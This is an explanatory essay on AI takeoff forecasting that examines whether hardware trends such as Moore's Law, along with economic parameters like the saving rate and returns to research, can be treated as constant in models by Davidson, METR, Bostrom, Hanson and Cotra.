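# Can Moore's Law and other economic parameters be treated as constant in models of AI takeoff?

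## What takeoff models hold constant

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. The mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback behind this idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a better successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) traces equations for this feedback to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Economists and AI forecasters have since built much larger models to estimate how long a takeoff would last and how fast computing, software and economic output would grow during it.

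All of these models take some quantities as given. A modeller may assume that computing keeps getting cheaper at its usual pace, or that people keep saving the same share of their income. Many such assumptions fit the last several decades well, but they are harder to defend for a period in which AI takes over the work that produced the trends.

### Inputs, equations and outputs

A takeoff model uses equations to calculate an output, usually a date, a duration or a growth rate, from inputs the modeller supplies. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from the first AI that can replace a company's whole coding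 staff to superintelligence, so its durations and Davidson's measure different things.

The central quantity in Davidson's simplest version is effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. For the largest AI training run, this equals software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent, so the growth rates of the three factors add. Davidson guessed that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them. If human investment alone raises effective compute roughly threefold a year, closing that gap takes about eight years.

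A more recent model, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), includes the feedback from AI to AI research and is still short enough to write out. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. The main equation is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human research labour, C is computing power and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI performs. As f rises, people crowd onto the tasks that remain: at f = 0.5 each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at f = 0.99 a hundred times as much. A further equation makes f rise with effective compute, C × S. Better software therefore automates more research, and more research improves the software. The exponents α, ζ and β never change within a run. The modeller also enters the paths of L and C in advance. Computing power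 grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, whatever the AI in the model is by then able to do. In the median run, f reaches 99% in 2032.

That single path for C combines how much companies spend with how much computing each dollar buys. Forecasters often call the growth in computing per dollar "Moore's Law", though the law itself is about the number of transistors on a chip.

### Moore's Law and the hardware trend

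Moore's Law began as a claim about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more components, but more complex chips also fail more often in manufacture, so at any time there is some number of components per chip at which each one is cheapest. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and observed that it was roughly doubling every year. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years. The *Press Kit* from Intel, which Moore co-founded, gives the law in its usual modern form, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost.

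Transistors per chip can grow faster than transistor density, the number per unit of area, because chips can also get larger. In Moore's 1975 figures, the number of components on the most complex chips rose about 65,000-fold between 1959 and 1975, based on the rule of yearly doubling. Chip area grew about 20-fold over that period, so density rose about 3,200-fold. Moore attributed a factor of 32 in the density increase to finer lines and a factor of 100 to cleverer circuits and devices.

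Neither figure measures a chip's speed. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found that operations per second rose by 36% a year. Faster chips may also cost more, so a takeoff model needs a measure of how much computing power a budget buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys in the form of a GPU, the main type of chip for training AI. The hardware trend is the yearly growth in operations per second per dollar. The research institute Epoch AI estimates it at about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, averaged over the AI chips that customers bought. In its comparison of two Nvidia chips, the recent GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

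These rates look similar but compound to very different totals. Over ten years, Moore's Law yields 32 times as many transistors per chip, Rahman's rate yields 22 times as many operations per chip, and Epoch AI's rate yields 54 times as many operations per dollar. Epoch AI's estimate is based on only three years of sales, and its 90% interval, from 36% to 66% a year, implies 22-fold to 159-fold growth over a decade. The name "Moore's Law" is also used loosely. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes it as a doubling of semiconductor efficiency roughly every 18 months, which comes to about a hundredfold in ten years.

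### The economic constants

Economists have their own long-lived regularities. In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that output per person grows at a roughly steady rate over the long run and that labour receives a roughly steady share of output. Trammell and Korinek note that both patterns have held up well across industrialised countries in the decades since. Growth theorists built models to reproduce them, and takeoff modellers inherited much of the machinery. The quantities that such models commonly fix are these:

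- The saving rate is the share of income that people invest instead of consuming.
- Depreciation is the share of machines, buildings and chips that wears out or goes out of date each year.
- The labour share is the part of total income that workers receive.
- Research and computing each take some share of income too. Trammell and Korinek put American spending on information-processing equipment below 2% of GDP.
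- Population growth matters because people have so far been the main source of new ideas. In a widely used class of growth models, technology cannot keep advancing at a steady rate unless the number of researchers keeps rising.
- The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the scarcest input limits the total, however plentiful the rest. For capital and labour, Trammell and Korinek take today's value to be no higher than 1.
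- Returns to research, written r, are the percentage growth in a technology that accompanies 1% growth in research input in the long run.

A model's result can depend heavily on the value at which it holds one of these parameters constant. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help. Its capital stock grows at the rate sA − d, where s is the saving rate, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and d is the depreciation rate. With made-up values of 25% for s, 0.4 for A and 5% for d, capital grows by 5% a year. Doubling the saving rate to 50% triples growth to 15%.

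### Three meanings of "constant"

A modeller who calls a quantity constant may mean that its level stays fixed. For example, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that the computing power available for AI experiments does not grow while AI improves its own software. More often, the modeller means that a growth rate stays fixed, as when METR assumes that human research labour grows by 10% every year after 2029. The weakest claim is that the equation for the growth rate stays fixed. In METR's model, α, ζ and β are constant, but software progress speeds up or slows down as labour, computing power and automation change.

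The difference between a fixed growth rate and a fixed equation is easy to miss in historical data. Suppose r is 4 for computer hardware, so that each doubling of research effort brings four doublings of operations per dollar in the long run. If research effort doubles every eight years, operations per dollar double every two years, and the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart for as long as research effort keeps growing at that rate. If AI systems then join the work and research effort doubles every four years, operations per dollar will double every year after a period of adjustment. Hardware growth will have risen from 41% to 100% a year, with r still at 4.

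Before the change, the price record for computing fit both "hardware doubles every two years" and "each doubling of research brings four doublings of hardware", because research effort had grown steadily throughout. A long, steady trend is therefore good evidence that the trend will continue under the conditions that produced it, but much weaker evidence about what happens when those conditions change. The rule linking research to hardware may also fail. Trammell and Korinek give reasons why returns to research could be higher when machines do the research than when people do.

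### Exogenous and endogenous quantities

A quantity is exogenous if the modeller sets it and nothing in the model can change it, and endogenous if the model's equations determine it, so that it responds to other quantities such as the amount of AI labour. In METR's model, computing power is exogenous, while software efficiency and the automated fraction of research are endogenous.

An exogenous growth rate can change over time. In METR's model, computing power grows more and more slowly after 2029, following a schedule the modeller set in advance. A growth rate can also stay constant when it is endogenous. In the hardware example, the two-year doubling resulted from research effort and r, and it would have continued indefinitely if research effort had kept growing at the same pace.

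Whether a quantity should be treated as exogenous depends on how much of the world the model covers. A single software company can take the price of chips as given, but in a model of the whole economy that price results from people's work and deliberate scheduling. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short account of Moore's forecast, calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry's engineers set out to meet it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, accordingly treats saving, investment and hardware progress as endogenous, but it adds no new human tasks over time and leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI.

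The extent of automation can also determine whether a quantity is set outside the model or within it. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), as long as people must do some of the work, long-run growth relies on technology that makes human workers more productive. Under full automation, growth becomes endogenous, at a rate proportional to the growth of computing power and robots.

### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

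Once a technology contributes to its own improvement, the shape of its growth depends on how strong the feedback is. Let A be the level of the technology and k a fixed number. A standard equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p − 1). If p is 1, the growth rate is always k, so A grows exponentially. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and growth is superexponential. The exponent p and r are different quantities, but Ord shows algebraically that when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing hardware, p is above 1 exactly when r is.

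When p is above 1, this equation produces hyperbolic growth, a kind of superexponential growth in which A reaches infinity at a finite date. If A starts at 1, that date is 1/((p − 1)k). Superexponential growth doesn't always do this. In Ord's counterexample, the right-hand side has A multiplied by its own logarithm, and the growth rate rises forever while A stays finite at every date. In the table, every column starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year (k = 0.1). To match this start, the column for Ord's type of curve uses dA/dt = kA(1 + ln A).

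| Year | p = 1 (exponential) | Ord's type (superexponential, never infinite) | p = 1.5 (hyperbolic) | p = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 4 | infinite |
| 15 | 4.5 | 33 | 16 | – |
| 19 | 6.7 | 295 | 400 | – |
| 20 | 7.4 | 595 | infinite | – |

For p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25. After five years, all four columns still lie between 1.6 and 2, a spread that measurement error could easily hide. The curve that never becomes infinite even stays above the one for p = 1.5 until after year 18. Ord concludes that no finite stretch of data can settle whether a process is heading for infinity, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to get there. Something outside the equation, such as a physical limit or a step that cannot go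 any faster, must take over before the date when the equation gives an infinite value. A hyperbola may still describe the years before that date better than an exponential does.

Davidson's takeoff forecast changed by years depending on whether trends were treated as fixed or responsive. Modeling human investment more fully, still without any help from AI, lengthened the best-guess takeoff from 8 years to about 12. When Davidson then let AI automation speed up software research, hardware research and GDP growth, the takeoff shortened to about 5 years.

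## What stayed steady in Moore's Law, and what did not

The pace of Moore's Law has already changed once, in 1975, when Moore revised it from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years. The slower pace then lasted roughly four decades, but chipmakers changed methods over time to sustain it, and they needed far more researchers at the end than at the beginning.

### Faster clocks, then more cores

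Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also made chips faster. Each time engineers shrank the transistors, they could also lower the voltage, so a square millimetre of chip gave off no more heat even though it held more transistors switching more often. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose from under a million in 1971 to more than three billion in 2004. By then the transistors were so small that current leaked through them even when they were off. Lowering the voltage further would have worsened the leak, and raising the clock speed at the same voltage would have overheated the chip, so clock speeds have risen little since.

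But transistor counts kept doubling, and designers used the extra transistors to build more cores, the units of a chip that calculate in parallel. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* analyses 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The number of cores alone accounts for 94% of the variation in their performance, compared with 48% for clock speed alone. Core count and transistor size together explain almost all of the progress.

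More cores help only if a program can split its work into parts that run at the same time. Neural networks can, because they repeat the same multiplications and additions on huge tables of numbers. Chip designers then built circuits specifically for that arithmetic. *AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how these chips gain speed and efficiency on AI calculations but lose both on other kinds. The hardware trend in a takeoff model is therefore a trend for one kind of computing. A program that must run one step at a time has gained much less since 2004.

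### Eighteen times the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured how much research it took to keep transistor counts doubling. It added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide from 1971 to 2014, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, whether it went on salaries or laboratories. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold.

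The study measures research output by growth in chip density, which it assumes was a constant 35% a year. Compounded continuously, that rate doubles density every two years. The industry needed about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the same pace. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, transistor counts would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014. Any slowdown in density growth would strengthen the finding, since more researchers would have achieved less. Bloom and colleagues (2020) also report a more than 18-fold increase in researchers in the version published in the *American Economic Review*.

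The estimated increase depends on which research is counted. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung spend much of their research money outside semiconductors, so the study used patents to estimate the semiconductor share. Stricter and looser versions of this adjustment give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold increase, but Intel was a new company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research, and most of that increase reflects its growing share.

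Crowding could also explain part of the result. If researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number less than doubles the flow of ideas, even when ideas are no harder to find. With a parallelization penalty of 3/4, one of the values Bloom and colleagues try, the 18-fold increase amounts to only about a 9-fold increase in useful effort. Discoveries from other fields, such as materials science, cannot explain the decline, because they would make chip researchers look more productive.

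### Why returns diminish slowly for chips

An 18-fold increase sounds like a case of steeply diminishing returns. Yet among the technologies in the study, chips have nearly the mildest. The measure of diminishing returns, β, comes from the equation

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

where A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. As A rises, the same research effort produces a lower growth rate, and β determines how quickly that happens. To estimate it, Bloom and colleagues divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips this is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole it is 3.4, and for corn yields it is 4.5 or 7.2, depending on which research counts. Only one of two measures for cotton gives a lower value than chips, because research productivity rose on that measure.

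Research productivity fell quickly for chips because chips improved so quickly. Each doubling of density raised the research effort needed to maintain the pace by only about 14%, but the industry went through more than 21 doublings in 43 years, which together raised the required effort roughly 18-fold. In the whole economy, a doubling of productivity raises the required research effort more than tenfold, but a doubling takes 46 years at 1.5% growth a year.

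The industry could afford this because demand for better chips kept growing. Bloom and colleagues suggest that computing is useful in so many parts of the economy that ever larger research budgets paid off. On these estimates, a modeller who holds the two-year doubling fixed also assumes that something will keep raising research effort by about 7% a year.

### How fast hardware improves now

Transistor density has since fallen behind the old pace. TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, introduced its 3-nanometre process in 2023. According to the LessWrong post *The pace of progress 4 years later*, this made the densest chips only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 from 2020, though the M1 had been ahead of the trend. For TSMC's next process, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports a claimed gain of just over 15%. Moore's original observation was about the cheapest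 way to make a component, but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*.

Computing has nevertheless continued to get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Growth was uneven over that period. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, it was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. The recent rate is higher, but three years with one large change of chip generation are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

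Energy efficiency has improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for operations per watt. The 2026 overview also gives 40% a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found doubling times of 3.0 years for AI chips and 2.7 years for GPUs in general.

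Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, uses a growth rate of 35% a year for operations per unit of chip area. Dean credits the rate to Epoch AI, whose similar figure, Rahman's 36%, is for whole chips. But Dean also gets about 35% per unit of area by comparing Nvidia's H100 with its planned Rubin chip. Performance was to rise sixfold over three years and chip area 2.4-fold, so performance per unit of area would rise about 2.5-fold.

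| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, AI chips bought 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 | Epoch AI |
| Performance per dollar, since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
| Operations per watt, leading AI chips | 40% | 2.1 | Epoch AI |
| Operations per unit of chip area, H100 to Rubin (projected) | 35% | 2.3 | Dean |
| Operations per chip, 16-bit numbers | 36% | 2.3 | Rahman |
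| AI performance per chip, since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 | Epoch AI |

Some of these differences come from what counts as an operation. A chip can multiply short numbers faster than long ones, so its speed depends on how many bits each number has. Rahman compares chips at a fixed 16 bits. Epoch AI's introduction to its hardware database estimates that raw operations per second grow only about 20% a year, before the gains from shorter numbers and from circuits built for AI. The 49% figure per dollar multiplies operations by the number of bits, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long shows no improvement. It therefore leaves out the gains from shorter numbers, which are one of the largest sources of progress in AI hardware.

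Performance per dollar also depends on which price is used. Epoch AI uses what customers pay for Nvidia's chips, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin, but values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. By this accounting, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys about two and a half times as much performance as one spent on Nvidia's GB300. If Nvidia cut its margin, performance per dollar would rise without any advance in technology. The price series from Our World in Data excludes electricity, cooling and buildings, so the cost of running a computation may follow a different trend.

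Nearly all these measures also use a chip's theoretical peak speed. A chip reaches that speed only when data arrive fast enough, and Epoch AI found that memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. On tasks that spend much of their time waiting for memory, real progress is slower than the rates in the table.

### Density, precision and design

Nvidia has published a breakdown of its own gains. In Hot Chips' *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a conference talk by Nvidia, the speed of a single chip at running AI models rises a thousandfold in about ten years. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* attributes only a 2.5-fold gain to the manufacturing advances between the 28-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes. A later version of the chart, in slides from the National Academies, extends the total to about 5,000-fold in 12 years:

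- Shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 4, contributed a factor of 32.
- More complex instructions, which do many multiplications and additions at once, contributed 12.5.
- Better manufacturing processes contributed 3.
- Skipping zeros in a model's weights contributed 2.
- Larger chips contributed another 2.

Of about 12 doublings, shorter numbers account for 5, design (the new instructions and the skipped zeros) for between 4 and 5, and manufacturing for fewer than 2. Epoch AI's finding that transistor size and core count explain almost everything seems to conflict with these figures because that study measured speed on 32-bit numbers and left out the special circuits for AI, which excluded most of what Nvidia credits to precision and design. Nvidia's breakdown may also give density too little credit, since special circuits take up space and smaller transistors made room for them.

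The gains from precision can't continue for long. A chip that already uses 4-bit numbers can halve their length only twice before it reaches a single bit. Epoch AI judges that the industry had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, and that common formats have little or no room to shrink further. For the step from Nvidia's B200 to Rubin, Dean expected a factor of 1.7 from the manufacturing process, 1.2 from a larger chip and only 1.1 from everything else. For the overall trend to hold, other sources of progress will have to replace lower precision, which contributed most in the last decade.

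### An industry plan or a learning curve

One explanation for the trend's regularity is that the industry planned it. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and design software at about the same time, usually from different companies. Each company's investment pays off only if the others are ready too, and a shared timetable reduces that risk. American chipmakers began to publish common roadmaps in the early 1990s, and an international version followed later that decade. Bloom and colleagues note that the doubling of density is often a target for research programmes. On this account, companies choose the pace and then raise research spending as much as they need to meet it, which is consistent with the trend staying steady while research effort rose 18-fold.

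But putting a target in a roadmap doesn't make it achievable. Clock speeds stopped rising as they had despite a timetable, and Moore had to change his own forecast after ten years. The industry's 2022 roadmap, quoted by Epoch AI, projected that the shrinking of chip features would level off around 2028. Coordination can explain why progress was so regular, but not why the industry could sustain a doubling every two years instead of every four.

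The other explanation is a learning curve. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building a plane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubled. Chipmakers also learn from production. As they find the causes of defects, a larger share of the chips in each batch works. If production grows exponentially, a learning curve also produces an exponential fall in cost over time, so a steady price trend is consistent with progress that depends on either time or production. Research spending also grows with production, because sales pay for it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this link in its growth model, where higher output finances further research. Time, production and research have all risen together, so we can't tell from the price record alone which of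 them drove progress.

Nvidia's breakdown is evidence that learning from production is not the full explanation, because making more chips of an existing design does not by itself produce a 4-bit number format or a new instruction. Production experience could still greatly affect prices, which the breakdown leaves out. The recent boom in AI chips is not a clean test either, because AI chips were only a small part of advanced chip production when the boom began. Dean estimates that in 2023 they used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two leading families of processes.

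The research equation of Bloom and colleagues is a kind of learning curve, based on total research instead of total production. Multiplying both sides by A^β shows that A^β rises each year in proportion to that year's research effort. With β at 0.2, density grows roughly as the fifth power of total research to date.

This lets us calculate what would happen if research spending stopped growing while density was doubling every two years. After t years of constant effort, density would have risen by a factor of (1 + 0.07t)^5, where 0.07 is β times the initial growth rate of 35%. It would rise 14-fold in ten years and 80-fold in twenty, compared with 32-fold and about a thousandfold on the old trend. The doubling time would lengthen to 3.4 years after a decade and 4.8 years after two.

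A learning curve based on production gives a different answer. Suppose total production doubles every two years and each doubling also doubles computing per dollar. Flat research spending would then make no difference as long as production kept growing. If yearly production levelled off as well, computing per dollar would rise only 4.5-fold over the next ten years. The planning explanation implies no particular rate. With flat budgets, companies would miss their target dates and set later ones, with the delay depending on how hard the research had become.

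The same distinction affects how AI researchers could speed up the trend. If progress depends on total research, a large number of them could speed it up before factories made any more chips, but to the extent that it depends on production experience, factories would also have to make more chips.

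## Forecasts that keep the hardware trend fixed

A forecaster can extend the hardware trend without knowing whether planning, research or production experience drives it. The simplest forecasts start with the computing power available today and the amount that some task needs. The number of doublings between the two, multiplied by the doubling time, gives the wait in years.

### Dating brain-scale hardware

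The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this method to the human brain in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Estimates of the brain's speed ranged from 10^14 operations per second, scaled up from a study of the retina, to 10^17, which comes from multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the firing rate. People usually put the doubling time of processor speed at 18 months, but the latest data suggested it might be as short as 12.

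Using these doubling times, Bostrom estimated that the world's best supercomputer would match the lower estimate of the brain between 2004 and 2008, and the higher one in about 2015 with a 12-month doubling or 2024 with an 18-month doubling. Simple arithmetic from the 1997 machine gives 2014 and 2022 for the higher estimate. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have such a machine.

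A postscript from October 2005 tests the lower estimate against IBM's Blue Gene/L, which had reached 260 trillion operations per second. This was a 170-fold increase in just under eight years, or a doubling about every 12.6 months, so the faster rate had been right for the world's top machine.

The dates for the higher estimate relied on the trend for much longer than Bostrom trusted it. He thought Moore's Law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, or past 2012. Processor speed might well keep doubling after that, but the past trend would no longer be a good reason to expect it, and a forecaster would have to study what was physically feasible. Bostrom also pointed out that research spending on chips had grown over the years and would eventually level off, which could slow progress.

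If the hardware trend stays fixed, AI keeps getting faster after it reaches human level. With hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months, the same AI program runs about a hundred times as fast after ten years. Bostrom also expected AI systems to help build better ones, but this speed-up doesn't depend on their help.

### Faster economic growth from an unchanged trend

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what steadily cheaper computers would do to the whole economy. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), used a standard growth equation with computers added:

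Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^c

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents show how much each input affects output. In the main example a is 0.25, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%, while b is 0.5 and c is 0.02. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson kept the sum below 1 to rule out superexponential growth.

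Labour can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. Three growth rates are exogenous: the human population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. Investors buy a machine only if it earns enough to cover interest and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. At first a machine that could do a person's job costs far more than the person's wage, so nobody builds one. The economy then grows at

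(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

The numerator adds up the gains from better technology, more people and cheaper computers. Dividing by 0.48 accounts for reinvestment, since extra output pays for more capital and computers, which produce more output.

Computer prices keep falling, and eventually a machine costs less to use than a person. Firms then build as many as they can profitably employ. Labour no longer depends on the slow growth of the human population, because output can buy more of it. The exponent of 0.25 therefore moves from people to computers, and the growth rate becomes

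(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

Output now doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The numerator of the growth formula has risen about fivefold, because falling computer prices now make labour cheaper as well. The denominator has roughly halved, because a larger part of production relies on inputs that can be bought with output. Together, these changes make growth about ten times faster, even though computer prices halve every two years before, during and after the transition.

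The jump requires prices to keep falling. If they stopped when machines took over, the same equation would give growth of 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%, no faster than before. A forecast of this kind depends on the hardware trend continuing through a complete change in the economy, though not on it accelerating.

The size of the jump also depends on the exponents. If some jobs stay exclusively human and people keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months. If all three exponents are 20% higher, and general technology improves more slowly to keep the earlier growth rate about the same, output doubles in less than six months.

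Hanson also replaced the sudden switch with a gradual one, in which computers take over jobs in order, starting with those where the human advantage is smallest. Suppose that advantage is three times as large for the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as for the job a quarter of the way up. Computers could then go from 25% to 75% of jobs in four years if output per person grew by 22% a year over that time. A smooth price trend can therefore produce a rapid transition even if computers don't become able to do every job at the same moment.

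Hanson calls these estimates conservative, mainly because technology improves no faster in the booming economy than it did before. But the model also assumes that new machines are ready as soon as someone orders them and that capital never wears out, both of which raise its growth estimates.

### Adding spending and algorithms

Later forecasts combined several fixed trends. The best known is a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra first estimated how much computing it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms.

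The estimates came from biology. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, the smallest centres on 10^28 operations, with the computing that a human brain does between birth and age 32 as its starting point. The largest, 10^41, is for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra gave most weight to estimates centred between 10^32 and 10^37. The report then calculates when a developer could afford that much computing, using three curves:

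- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the computing required every two to three years, up to a maximum that differs between the biological estimates.

Cotra estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050 and a 78% chance by 2100. She described the curves as a "business-as-usual" trajectory.

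The ceilings keep the curves from reaching absurd values, but the hardware ceiling has little effect on the median date. At Cotra's rate, a millionfold fall in price takes about 50 years, so the hardware curve is close to a plain exponential from 2025 until mid-century. The spending limit matters sooner. Spending starts at $1 billion for a training run in 2025, reaches 1% of GDP in the early 2040s, and can then grow only as fast as the economy.

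All three curves depend on time, not on what AI can do. The forecast price of computing in 2046 would be the same even if AI were already doing half of all research in 2045.

### The case for extrapolation

Supporters of fixed trends can point to a long record. Bostrom noted that Moore's Law had continued through the moves from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's forecast with several years of later measurements and finds that its assumptions about hardware prices and spending were about right.

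The forecast for algorithms was much less accurate. Cotra expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. The estimate relied mostly on one study, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not measure progress on that goal as directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program had become an easy task. A good fit to past data is therefore useful only if the data measure the right thing. Cotra said that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of the report's main parts.

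Another advantage of a fixed trend is that it needs few assumptions. To make hardware respond to AI, a modeller must estimate returns to research, the parallelization penalty, how much research AI does and how well it substitutes for people. Errors in these estimates could easily outweigh the benefit of a more realistic equation. Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, makes a related point in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He values Cotra's method because its assumptions are explicit, so people can debate them and test them over time.

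But a model with few assumptions depends more heavily on each of them. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's Law continues, since exponential growth will eventually meet any computing requirement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that every forecast has background assumptions of this kind, and that AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down. That reply is stronger for near arrival dates than for distant ones. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued more narrowly that the model was overconfident because it used single, unchanging values for the price halving time and for algorithmic progress.

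Fixed hardware trends are easiest to defend for the years before AI does much research. While research effort keeps growing at its usual rate, making hardware progress depend on that effort changes the forecast very little. But research effort can start growing faster before AI automates much of it, because AI can also change how much money people spend on research. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* describes how profitable AI products could attract investment, which would speed up progress in chips and algorithms and lead to more profitable products. This loop would accelerate the trend even if people did all of the research.

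The last defence of a fixed trend is that it gives a bound on the date of transformative AI, even if it gives a poor central estimate. Cotra calculated when developers could afford one expensive way of building it. By then, someone may have built it that way or found a cheaper way, so the date is a soft upper limit. If AI makes computing cheaper, that date only moves earlier. Davidson's later model includes this feedback and allows more spending, which moves the median from 2053 to 2043.

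The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this is a limit only if the compute-intensive method works. If larger models of the current kind stop improving, the computing they would have needed is no guide to when a different kind will succeed. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky accepts that the method might fail, but judges that something close to it would probably work given enough computing and decades of further innovation. Events since then favour Karnofsky on this point. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that larger training runs have mostly kept producing the expected improvements.

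The bound also fails if hardware progress slows because budgets level off or hardware reaches physical limits. A forecast that ignores these constraints overestimates progress, even if it also underestimates acceleration by ignoring AI's help. Cotra expected the estimated probability to be too high for dates as early as 2025, when shortages of data or slow testing could delay AI that was already affordable. She expected it to be too low for dates as late as 2075, because researchers would probably have found another route by then.

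### How errors grow with the horizon

Even if the trend stays steady, a forecaster may have its rate slightly wrong. If the assumed continuous growth rate differs from the true one by d, the forecast is wrong by a factor of e^(dT) after T years. Prices halve every two years in Hanson's forecast, a continuous rate of 0.347 a year, and every 2.5 years in Cotra's, a rate of 0.277. The difference is 0.07, so their forecasts of computing per dollar differ by a factor of 1.4 after five years and 8 after 30.

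| Rates compared | d per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2 or 2.5 years | 0.07 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Growth of 49% or 32% a year | 0.12 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 11 | 38 |
| Doubling every 12 or 18 months | 0.23 | 3.2 | 10 | 102 | 1,024 |

The middle row compares Epoch AI's estimates of growth in performance per dollar since 2023 and since the early 2010s. The bottom row compares Bostrom's two doubling times.

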